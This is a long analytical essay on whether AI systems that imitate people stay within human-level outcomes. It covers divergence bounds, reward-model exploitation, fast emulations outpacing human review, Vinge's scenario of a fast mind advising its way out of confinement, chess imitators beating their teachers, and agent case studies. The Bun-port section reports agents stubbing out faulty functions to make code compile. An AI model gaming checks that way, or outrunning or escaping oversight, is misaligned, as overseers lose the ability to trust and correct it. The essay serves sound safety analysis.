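Kwa and colleagues say that the weakness also applies to KL limits on occupancy measures. The $\chi^2$ limit is more robust. By the inequality that Laidlaw and colleagues use in their proof, the average reward can't rise by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If that standard deviation is finite, a large gain therefore requires a large divergence. In the example with rewards above a million, $\chi^2$ is about $10^8$.

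Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they examined. Samples of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model had roughly normally distributed rewards, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But the models were small, and the favourable theorem for light tails assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which they doubt holds in practice. They also expect that future rewards could have heavy tails, because such distributions are common in the real world.

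A near-zero KL divergence from human behaviour over a whole run limits the probability of every event, so the system can't make a rare disaster likely. But a high average reward doesn't imply a good result, because it may come almost entirely from a few runs in which the system exploited an error.

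## Does a perfect imitation of a person stay human-bounded when it runs faster?

A perfect imitation of a person satisfies the per-step bound at any speed, but a fast one breaks the clock-matched bound, as in the example of the hundred million lines. Speed can also break the step-matched outcome bound, which depends on the world reacting to the imitation as it would have reacted to the person.

Suppose training has removed every error from the imitation of the engineer, and no reward pulls it away from her behaviour. In every situation, it gives each action the same probability she would, so the divergence is zero and no errors build up. It differs from her only in running 1,000 times faster. *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of brain emulations, or ems, calls a worker at this speed a kilo-em.

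### A human mind on a faster clock

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early argument that speed alone could defeat human control. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) replies to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines, or build rules into them, and still use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with advice that seemed helpful and also happened to set them free. Five years of the prisoner's planning would take less than three minutes of the masters' time.

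The prisoner in this story is an ordinary person. Vinge calls such a mind weakly superhuman and thinks that strong superhumanity would take more than speed. He implies that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would not arrive at any human insight. He also guesses, without giving a reason, that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years. A kilo-em would need 57 calendar years to live through that many, so even if Vinge is right, burn-out might not limit the engineer's imitation.

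A weak point in the argument is that the prisoner learns about the masters only at the masters' speed. If they read one message a day, the prisoner has more than 2,700 years to write each one but gets only one reply in that time to learn whether it worked. The extra thinking time helps with planning but doesn't supply new evidence. How much this protects the masters depends on how predictable they are.

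Bostrom's description of speed superintelligence also contrasts a fast mind with a slow world. In the passage that Milan reproduces, a person whose mind runs at 10,000 times normal speed sees a friend drop a teacup. The cup seems to take several hours to reach the carpet, which gives the person time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so it would actually last about 75 subjective minutes at that speed. Bostrom adds that at a million times human speed, an emulation could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

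A slow world also holds back a fast emulation. A kilo-em waits a subjective week for a ten-minute test suite to run. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a speed superintelligence might partly cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Either would make its situation less like those in which people have been observed working.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a system that only gets faster does not get more intelligent. On that assumption, the engineer's imitation is exactly as intelligent as she is. But Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs do the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because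 the designers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Any number of doublings takes less than four years in total.

Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this process before speed became infinite. Manufacturing would probably slow it down much earlier. If a tenth of the original two-year cycle goes into manufacturing and testing that faster thinking can't shorten, no cycle takes less than about ten weeks. Speed would then double about every ten weeks, which is still extremely fast, but it would not become infinite after four years.

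Speed can also lead to higher intelligence indirectly. Chalmers doubts that emulating brains would by itself lead to greater-than-human intelligence, because a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original, but he adds that emulated brains on fast hardware might find another path much sooner than people would. This matters for outcome bounds because, within a year, the engineer's imitation might build a new AI system that imitates nobody, using only steps that she might have taken herself. Limits on the imitation's steps would not apply to the new system's behaviour.

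### The timing dilemma

The imitation theorems compare sequences of steps. How they apply to a system whose steps are a thousand times shorter depends on whether an action's timing counts as part of the action, and either choice causes a problem. This is an inference from the theorems' premises, not a stated result.

If timing counts, the imitation fails the per-step bound at the first step, just as it fails Zhang and colleagues' standard for chess programs. The engineer never completes a second's work within a millisecond, so the divergence is infinite, even though she would have made every one of the same keystrokes.

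If timing doesn't count, the divergence is zero. But the step-matched bound also requires a fair environment, and a difference in speed can make the environment unfair. The rest of the world moves on by a second after each of the engineer's steps, but by only a millisecond after each of the imitation's.

For example, the engineer wants to remove an old table from the customer database. She emails the colleague who uses it, does a day of other work and then deletes the table if nobody has objected. If the table still matters, the colleague objects within the working day 99 times out of 100. The imitation sends the same email, does the same 28,800 steps of other work and checks its inbox 29 seconds later. The colleague hasn't read the email yet, so the imitation deletes the table, as the engineer would have done if she had seen no objection. The probability of deleting a table that still matters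 rises from 1% to almost 100%, even though the imitation copies her perfectly at every step.

The chain rule shows where the difference comes from. Write $\mu^i$ for the environment's responses to the imitator and $\mu^d$ for its responses to the demonstrator. If they differ, the divergence of a whole run has a second sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\pi^i}_T\,\|\,P^{\pi^d}_T\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^i\,\|\,\pi^d\big)\Big]+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu^i\,\|\,\mu^d\big)\Big].$$

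Each term is conditional on the history so far, and both averages are over the imitator's runs. For a perfect imitation, the first sum is zero, but the empty inbox alone adds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, to the second. Better copying can't reduce the second sum, so a per-step bound on the imitation implies nothing about its outcomes here.

Showing the imitation a clock does not restore fairness, because the clock is part of the environment and advances by different amounts for the person and the imitation after the same action. The clock may still help in practice. A sensible engineer who had done a day's work in half a minute would probably wait for her colleague, and a good imitation of her would probably wait too. But she has never been in that situation, so we can't check this against her records.

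Sandberg (2018) calls the general problem a "cybernetic gap", a growing difference in speed between computation and the people who have to control it. He also describes an "ethical gap" between the speed of computation and that of the human world, which makes it harder to set goals for a fast process. The colleague with the unread email is a small example of the cybernetic gap, because a check at human speed has no effect on the imitation.

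How much the dilemma matters depends on the work. If nobody edits the company's hundred million lines of code while they are being read, a fast reader sees the same code as a slow one, so the environment is approximately fair and the step-matched bound approximately holds. Developers could also make the environment fair by simulating it and speeding up the simulation as much as the imitation, since speeding up an agent and its environment together doesn't change how they interact.

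Chalmers recommends virtual worlds for early AI systems for a different reason. People could study the systems there before giving them access to the real world. He also points out that a virtual world that leaks nothing would be pointless, because a useful system has to affect people somehow. If the results of a thousand simulated years come out after one calendar year, the step-matched theorems still give no bound on results by that date.

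### Nobody has worked for a thousand years

Even in a fair environment, the step-matched bound compares the imitation with an engineer who works for a thousand years. The imitation completes the steps of a forty-year career in three and a third days, so for the rest of the year the bound depends on engineer behavior that nobody has ever observed.

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, an exchange about training AI to do safety research, considers a system trained to act exactly as a particular alignment researcher would. It notes that the system would have to work out of distribution, in situations unlike those in its training data. A person who changes jobs might spend a few months in unfamiliar situations, but a kilo-em spends almost its whole run in them.

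This limits what it can mean to call an imitation perfect. Two imitations that differ only after the first forty subjective years fit every record of the engineer's work equally well, so no test could show that an imitation has zero error.

The type of imitation makes some difference. Chalmers defines an emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. If those processes would work the same way in an older mind, an emulation gives some evidence of what the engineer would do next. A system that has learned only from her recorded choices may produce them by an entirely different process, so there is less reason to expect its choices to match hers outside the record.

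The question of what she would do after 900 years may also not have an answer. She would need a body that does not age, and someone would have to stipulate other details, such as whether she remembers everything or forgets most of it, and whether the people she knows live as long as she does or die after eighty years. Each choice could lead to different behaviour, and none of them gives the behaviour of the actual engineer.

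Another option is to define the answer by running a complete model of her brain, with a specified body and surroundings. This gives a definite probability for every action, however late in the run. But a perfect copy of that model then agrees with the reference by definition. If $p$ is the imitation's probability of causing some disaster and $q$ is the reference's, the bound is only $p=q$, which gives no reason to think that $q$ is small. We expect a real person's probability to be small because of our experience with people, who live for about a century at most.

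Christiano used this kind of counterfactual in early writing about how to specify an AI's goals. He proposed defining the goal as whatever a particular person would settle on after deliberating for an extremely long time in an idealised setting with enormous computing power. A model of the person and a description of the setting together determine the answer, so the definition can be mathematically precise even if no computer could ever find that answer. But a precisely defined answer can still be a bad one. Christiano's proposal depends on the deliberation ending well, just as an outcome bound depends on the long-lived engineer remaining safe.

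The missing reference is a problem for long runs, and a company can do a large amount of work without running any copy for that long. *The Age of Em* estimates that the hardware cost of an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. A thousand copies of the engineer at human speed would then cost about as much as one kilo-em, and each copy would live only one subjective year per calendar year, well within the range of an ordinary career. But no single copy would have read all the code.

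### A small risk, a thousand times as often

Suppose that in any year there is a chance of 1 in 10,000 that the engineer does something grave, such as selling the company's customer data. Over a forty-year career, her total risk is 0.4%. Her imitation goes through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, so if the risk is constant and independent from year to year, the probability that it commits the act by the end of the calendar year is

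$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{1000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

At every step, the imitation is exactly as likely to commit the act as she would be. But by the end of the first calendar year, its cumulative risk is about 950 times the 0.01% risk for a person acting in real time. After ten calendar years, the probability that the imitation has committed the act is 63%.

The 9.5% figure depends heavily on assuming that risk is constant and independent. Every row of the table starts with an average risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. The centuries are measured in subjective time.

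| How the risk behaves | Forty-year career | One calendar year at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every century | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| Stays constant | 0.40% | 9.5% |
| Doubles every century | 0.46% | Nearly 100% |
| One person in 100 has a risk of 1% a year, and the rest have none | 0.33% | 1.0% |

The risk over a career is almost the same in all four cases, but the risk over the accelerated years ranges from 1% to near certainty. Telling a constant risk from one that doubles every century would take records of more than 40,000 complete careers, and those records would still cover only the first forty years. The starting risk is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000 a year, an employer would need about 30,000 person-years without a single case, for example from 1,000 engineers working for thirty years.

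In the last row, the risk is a fixed trait of the person. An imitation of one of the 99 safe people never commits the act, at any speed, while an imitation of the unsafe one almost certainly does so within the calendar year. A clean record is only weak evidence that the engineer is safe. Twenty years of work without incident lowers the chance that she is the unsafe one only from 1% to 0.8%.

The risk may also depend on calendar time. Perhaps the engineer would sell the data only if a criminal offered her money, and such offers arrive at the same rate however fast anyone thinks. The imitation's risk for the calendar year would then stay at 0.01%. But a worker who finishes far more projects probably handles more valuable data and might attract more offers.

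A thousand copies working at human speed also go through 1,000 subjective years in total, so they have the same 9.5% chance of at least one grave act if their risks are independent. The risks may not be independent, because the copies are the same person. A forged email that would deceive one copy would probably deceive every copy that received it. Shared weaknesses like this make it less likely that any copy commits a grave act in a given year, but more likely that many copies fail together.

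For very rare events, a thousandfold increase in exposure may still be acceptable. If the engineer's one in a billion risk of deleting the customer database in a working year stays constant, it adds up to only about 4 in a million over the accelerated year. The increase matters most for acts that are unlikely, but not extremely unlikely, within one career.

### The trusted-person reply

Some people accept all of this and still think a fast imitation could be safe, as long as it imitates the right person. If the engineer would never misuse the company's data, it might not matter how many years she has.

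*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a post from the AI safety community, argues for imitating a safety researcher. Developers could run a faithful simulation of a human faster as technology advances, so faster progress elsewhere in AI would not immediately leave it behind. They could then have "justified trust" in what would in effect be a superhuman alignment researcher. A longer version of the plan, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, led to a debate on the forum LessWrong in 2025. The plan tries to achieve something similar to uploading, which means transferring a person's mind to a computer, but through imitation learning instead of a brain scan.

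Chalmers offers some support for this view. He expects AI made of emulated or enhanced humans to share the basic values of the people it came from. It would probably inherit their imperfections, but people understand those well. He adds that differences in values may grow if designers make many copies of one person or adjust the copies afterwards.

The reply replaces the claim that the system can do only what people can do with trust in the person's good intentions. A kilo-em that reads all the company's code in 28 hours is then a benefit of the plan. Trusting someone's good intentions is reasonable, and people do it when they give someone a powerful position. But here it also requires assuming that the person's values would not change for the worse over a thousand subjective years, which no human has lived long enough to confirm.

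The obstacle described in the post is that the imitation should learn to predict the person during training, but her behaviour also depends on the world around her. If the model has to predict that world too, it is no longer simply a copy of her. The post therefore proposes training in a very carefully constructed environment, though it is unclear, according to the post, how difficult this would be.

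Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, doubted, among other objections, that an imitation would generalise to unfamiliar situations. The plan's proposer answered that generalisation is improving rapidly in practice. Where it remains hard, he thought, it could be made equally hard for the system's abilities and for its values. This second point matters more, and it is doubtful for long runs. An imitation could keep the engineer's skill with code, which it uses at every step, but lose her scruples, which rarely affect what she does.

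Dai also worried that uploaded people might do terrible things if they controlled the resources of entire stars or galaxies, since power might corrupt them. The proposer suggested choosing the first uploads for their philosophical competence and governing the society of emulations well. Dai replied that such a group would not represent humanity's views, so many people would oppose the plan. He also asked why the first uploads would upload everyone else. The proposer said he could not ensure even his own place among them.

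In a discussion headed *A world of competing human emulations*, another participant similarly argued that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever before. The reply was that the early emulations should shape their society's culture and regulations into a stable form. This plan depends on a small group of people behaving well when nobody else can stop them, and we can learn little about that from how people behave in ordinary jobs. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an earlier discussion of the same idea, noted that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them may not be either.

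Trust in a person also usually relies on other people being able to check their work. If a colleague takes ten minutes to review a code change, a kilo-em waits for a subjective week. If it doesn't wait, it can make a week's worth of further changes before the review is done. An employer who has trusted the engineer for ten years has evidence about how she behaves when others review her work, but much less about how she behaves without review.

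The post *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that AI may end up only somewhat more intelligent than people. One commenter replied that a genius running at 10,000 times human speed on 10,000 processors, with instant access to the internet, would amount to an "AI god". The post's writer agreed that AIs equivalent to simulated humans would end up with most of the power on Earth if nobody restrained them. But he expected them to be easier to oversee than an overwhelmingly intelligent system, because people could stop separate instances from interacting and control their memory and processing time.

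A second commenter objected that a group of AIs that is collectively far smarter than any group of humans is about as hard to oversee as a single highly intelligent AI. The writer accepted this for a large group that interacts freely over a long subjective time. They still disagreed, mostly about whether people would restrict the group before that happened. One possible restriction is to slow down the simulation's clock, which Chalmers suggests for simulated systems with undesirable properties. This would give reviewers time to catch up, but it would sacrifice the speed that made the imitation attractive.

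Short runs avoid most of these problems. In the uploading debate, the proposer described running an emulation for twenty seconds to warn a person about steps in their reasoning that they would soon regret. We have plenty of evidence about what people do in twenty seconds, and such a run adds almost nothing to the exposure. An emulated safety researcher who thinks for a thousand subjective years would be far more useful, but the case for trusting them would depend on extrapolating from a single human career.

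## Have human-like steps added up to more than human results in practice?

Sometimes they have. Chess programs that learned only to predict the moves of weak players play better than those players. In May 2026, AI agents took 11 days to finish a programming job that would have taken three engineers about a year, according to the engineer in charge. But programs that copy strong chess players mostly play worse than those players, and AI agents that did all the engineering for two research projects wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected.

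The gains came from speed, volume, averaging and search. Speed and volume (many copies working at once) only increase the number of steps taken by a given date. Averaging can remove mistakes that individual people make, and search means examining possible continuations before choosing a step. Averaging and search change which steps the system takes, so it can beat its demonstrators in the same number of steps.

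### Copying weak chess players

Each of the nine Maia chess models learned from games between players in one band of 100 rating points and picks its moves without looking ahead. Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every model still plays above its band. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. In 2022, *Neural Networks for Chess* gave Maia 1100's rating in fast games on Lichess as 1487. A player with that rating should score close to 90% against the people whose games the model learned from.

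Maia assigns a probability to every move. According to the project's code page, *maia-chess*, the models always play the same move in a given position. Suppose that players rated 1100 find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of ten mistakes, each 6% of the time. A player from this group makes a mistake 60% of the time, but a model that always picks the group's most common move always plays the best one. Picking the most common move doesn't help where most players make the same mistake. Anderson and colleagues say that when a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time, and that it still makes many human-like blunders.

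Every move Maia picks in this way is one that people often play, but Maia still doesn't satisfy a tight per-step bound. Always playing a move that people choose half the time adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats, per move, which comes to about 26 nats over a 38-move game. Although each move is common, a person would make all 38 of those choices only about once in 275 billion games.

### When a copy can beat its teachers

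Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when an imitator can outperform every expert in its training data. In their model, $k$ experts respond to the same situations, and a learner with unlimited data copies the mixture of their responses. If $f_i$ is the policy of expert $i$ and $R$ is the average reward over a fixed collection of situations, a learner that samples from the mixture $\bar f$ earns

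$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

So in this model, a faithful copy does no better than the best expert. It can do better if developers lower the sampling temperature $\tau$. This usually means raising each option's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example with ten mistakes, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the best move from 40% to 82%, and a temperature near zero raises it to almost 100%.

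Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a model trained to copy experts, when sampled at a low enough temperature, beats a single expert who makes random errors. It also beats a group of experts who each answer perfectly in one area and guess everywhere else. For example, if one engineer knows databases and another knows networks, the most common answer to a database question comes from the first engineer, because the second one's guesses are spread over many wrong answers. At a low temperature the copy gives the most common answer, so it does well in both areas, which neither engineer can.

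To test the theory, researchers trained three chess models on the text of Lichess games, one each on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against versions of Stockfish with known ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Compared with ordinary sampling, the low temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The gain was therefore concentrated in a small number of positions where an ordinary player might blunder.

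The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that its training data was not varied enough for averaging to help. The moves in that data were less varied than those in the other two sets, though the researchers could measure this only in common positions. But both successful models also stopped at a rating of about 1500, so part of the limit may come from what a small model can do without being given the board position.

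They also say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise, because averaging only removes errors. In a follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation, and study them using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge. The first two correspond roughly to the theorems on random errors and areas of expertise. Generalisation is the most relevant to safety, because a system that extends its teachers' skills to new problems could go beyond what any of them knew.

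### Copying strong players

Averaging helps less when the players being copied are better. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe that the Maia models improve much less from one rating band to the next than the players do. They found that the model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was clearly weaker than those players in most kinds of game, contrary to the Maia team's claim that every model plays above its band. Go programs that copied top professionals had likewise reached only a middling expert level.

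Strong players probably gain more from looking several moves ahead, which Maia doesn't do. The exception that Jacob and colleagues mention fits this explanation. In bullet chess, where each player has about a minute for the whole game, the Maia model for the 1900 band was not clearly weaker than the players it learned from. People have little time to plan in bullet and must rely on intuition, while Maia chooses its moves the same way regardless of the clock. Whether this model matches those players therefore depends on how much time they get, and its relative gain in bullet comes from speed.

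### Searching among human-like moves

Jacob and colleagues then gave such imitators a limited ability to look ahead. Before each move, their program simulates 50 lines of play, favoring moves the imitator considers likely. This preference can be made stronger or weaker, and it has much the same effect as a KL penalty. The table shows how often the program predicted the move a person had played. The third column gives the result for the best setting.

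| Players predicted | Imitator alone | Imitator with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The differences are small but larger than the statistical error, and in chess they grow with player strength. The effect on results was much larger. With search, the program won more than 85% of its games against the imitator, and some versions won more than 90% while still predicting people better.

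The per-step comparison would have done little to predict this, since the stronger program was also the more human-like one. However, its opponent was the Maia model for the 1900 band, which falls hundreds of rating points short of the people it copies. Winning 85% to 90% of games corresponds to an advantage of about 300 to 400 points, which may only make up that shortfall. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the program against people and claim only that it would match players at that level better. The later chess model Allie uses search for a similar purpose, with results close to those of its human opponents.

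Jacob and colleagues also tested search in the no-negotiation version of Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players give orders to their units at the same time. Their program maximises its expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from a policy that imitates human players, the same kind of penalty that developers use for language models. With $\lambda=0.1$, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of it. With $\lambda=0.001$, it predicted human orders less well but played much better, averaging 32.9% of the points in games between players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs, compared with 7.9% for the imitator.

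The penalty alone does little to guarantee that play stays close to people's. Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence from the imitator is at most about $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is the highest possible reward. If a game is worth at most one point, this bound allows a divergence of 10 nats on a single decision when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 1,000 nats when $\lambda$ is 0.001. The evidence that the first version stayed close to people is therefore its measured accuracy, which shows only how often it agreed with people about the most likely order.

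### Limiting tempo separately

In chess and Diplomacy, a fast player has to wait for the others. In the video game StarCraft II, everyone acts continuously and at the same time, so a player who acts faster gets more steps. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached expert human level in the game in 2019, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Jacob and colleagues note that its training included a KL penalty for departing from the policy learned from people. The penalty was meant to help AlphaStar explore and to keep its strategies varied.

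DeepMind also limited how many actions AlphaStar could take within a few seconds. The KL penalty discourages the program from choosing different actions than people would in the same situation, but it doesn't limit how quickly the program acts. Without a separate limit, a program with ordinary human tactics could win battles by giving orders to every unit faster than any person can click. The action limit therefore partly serves as a clock-matched bound, because it brings the number of steps the program can take in a match closer to what a person can manage.

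AlphaStar shows that designers can control a system's speed directly when they can define and count its steps. It isn't evidence about pure imitation, because the program became strong largely by playing against itself.

### Ten-minute shifts

Many short human steps can also achieve less than one person working for the same total time. Ought, a non-profit that worked on AI safety, studied whether people can solve hard problems by dividing the thinking into small pieces. Ought (2018) describes a web app called Relay, in which participants take turns changing a shared workspace. Each has a strict time limit, such as ten minutes, but may use that time as they like. In 2020, Ben Goldhaber, who created the app, and Owain Evans described relays on mathematics problems.

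People working in relays had difficulty with problems that took more than ten minutes to understand. Some of these problems seem to have been unsolvable this way, however many people took a turn. Some participants spent their time cleaning up notes and writing clear next steps for the person after them.

Handovers can stop a relay's progress. Suppose that each participant has ten minutes, the first has nothing to read, and each shift adds half a minute to the next person's reading. The twenty-first participant then spends the whole shift reading, so the relay gets 105 minutes of productive work however many people take part. To get further, someone has to shorten the notes without losing anything important, which may itself require understanding the whole problem.

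Failed relays with only a few people are weak evidence against the general idea, because its supporters expected hard problems to need much larger groups and some automation. The experiments do show that the number of human-like steps is a poor guide to results if each step starts with little knowledge of the earlier ones. A single imitation of the engineer that remembers all its work would avoid this problem, but a thousand copies that each work on a project for ten minutes would avoid it only if they had a good way to pass on what they had learned.

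### AI agents at work

Developers train the AI agents that companies use today partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, so the agents are not pure imitations of people. Their results can show how speed and volume affect work made up of fairly ordinary steps, but not what a pure imitation of a person would do over a long run.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its AI model Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign, and that Claude had sent requests faster than human operators could have. Checks designed for human speed may fail in such a case even if each request looks ordinary. However, this is the company's own account, and a high request rate does not measure how much the attackers achieved.

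*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. The agents used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and finished in 11 days, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. At their peak, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

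His figures suggest that most of the gain came from volume. About 64 agents ran at once for 11 days, or nearly 17,000 hours of agent time. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year. On these numbers, an agent got less done in an hour than an engineer would have, although it produced text several times faster than people type. One reason is the amount of checking, since in a typical group of four agents, one wrote code, two looked for errors and one made the corrections.

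About 70 engineers working eight hours a day for the 11 days would also have put in 6,000 hours. One person could not have come close to finishing the port in that time, but a large team that divided the work well perhaps could have. Such a team would have been hard to organise, since every member would have needed to learn the code and follow the same conventions.

The agents faced the same handover problem as Ought's participants. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common code patterns, and Claude wrote the rules into a guide for the translating agents. But agents working on the same files soon disrupted each other's changes. When he asked them to make all the code compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He corrected their instructions each time and restarted the work.

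The port could also be tested unusually well, because Bun already had a large test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one operating system, the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The tests didn't catch everything, and the new version introduced 19 known regressions (faults in things that had worked before), all of which Sumner says his team has fixed.

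Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025, so his estimate of the time saved is not independent. The work would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges outside developers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, the company's released programming tool, which supports one part of Sumner's account, that Anthropic had put the new version to use.

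### Research without a test suite

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work that is much harder to check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

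The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from a fix to the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised poorly justified experiments, unclear writing and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

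Both agents could have taken more steps, since they left more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Another AI system reviewed the drafts, never recommended acceptance, and identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Running the same process faster or for longer would probably not have solved the problem.

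Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The comparison was also not matched for time, because the original authors spent months on their papers and nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The result counts against the claim that these agents can fit months of research into a week, but a person with only a week might also have failed.

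The two cases may have turned out differently because the agents in the port could check their work more easily. A test could expose a bad step soon after an agent took it, so extra agents mostly added progress. The research agents had no reliable way to tell which idea deserved more time. But Sumner also used a newer model and supervised his agents much more closely, so the cases don't isolate the effect of checking. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Fable 5, which would remove the difference in models.

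## Which kind of bound does each safety argument need?

AI agents produced both the Bun port and the rejected research papers in fairly ordinary steps, but the results were very different. An argument that starts from human-like steps therefore needs another premise to support a conclusion about results, and which premise it needs depends on the conclusion.

Conjecture's writing on cognitive emulation is a good test case because it contains versions of five such arguments. A cognitive emulation follows the steps of human reasoning without copying the physical workings of the brain. Conjecture hopes that developers will understand such a system well enough to keep its abilities in what it calls a human-like regime. It also proposes testing whether emulations can replace the people in any scheme without breaking the scheme or drastically changing how it behaves.

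### "It reasons as people do, so we can predict it"

For the engineer's imitation, the argument goes like this:

1. In the situations it meets, the imitation chooses as the engineer would, and for the same reasons.
2. Her colleagues can predict what she would choose in those situations.
3. So her colleagues can predict what the imitation will choose.

A per-step bound makes this valid, and the bound doesn't have to hold for every possible history. It is enough if the divergence is small on average over the imitation's own runs:

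$$\mathbb E_{h\sim P^{\pi^i}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^i(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi^d(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the engineer's colleagues would guess her next choice correctly 90% of the time in these situations. With a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that they guess the imitation's next choice correctly at least 89.997% of the time, however fast the imitation runs.

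But speed affects which situations the imitation meets, while training measures the divergence in the engineer's situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks led to failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation is most useful if its runs resemble those in real use, including in length.

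Conjecture's emphasis on reasoning helps with this premise, because a system that reaches the engineer's choices by the same process is more likely to match her in new situations. Conjecture allows either a neural network or an ordinary program to do the underlying work, as long as nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

Human reasoning is itself partly opaque. Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody understands how, and it concedes that much of human intuition is Magic. One reader of the proposal, a club-level chess player, thought that most of their skill was a sense of which moves look good, which they had trained through practice and couldn't put into words. AlphaZero seemed to them to play the same way. A system that is good at chess for the same reasons as people might therefore be no easier to understand than AlphaZero.

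The premise that colleagues can predict the engineer also holds only within limits. They know how she behaves over an ordinary career, and the imitation gets through the equivalent of one in just over three days. Even within that time, her next choice is much easier to predict than where her work will lead. If each guess is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of correctly guessing the next hundred choices is about 1 in 38,000. Colleagues can correct their forecasts as they watch the engineer, because a hundred choices take her nearly two minutes. The imitation makes them in a tenth of a second, which is too fast for anyone to correct a forecast along the way.

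A per-step bound supports the claim that people can predict what kind of choice the imitation will make in a familiar situation, but not a claim about the results of a year's work.

### "It is no likelier than a trusted person to cause the harm"

Here the harm is the deletion of the customer database:

1. The engineer is very unlikely to delete the customer database.
2. The imitation is hardly more likely to delete it than she is.
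3. So the imitation is very unlikely to delete it.

The premise that compares the engineer's risk with the imitation's is an outcome bound, and the argument is valid only if both probabilities refer to a stated period. A step-matched bound is enough if the engineer's risk is measured per million steps of work. If it is measured per calendar year, the argument needs a clock-matched bound, because a step-matched bound doesn't account for the imitation's longer exposure, which raises its risk, as in the example of the stolen customer data.

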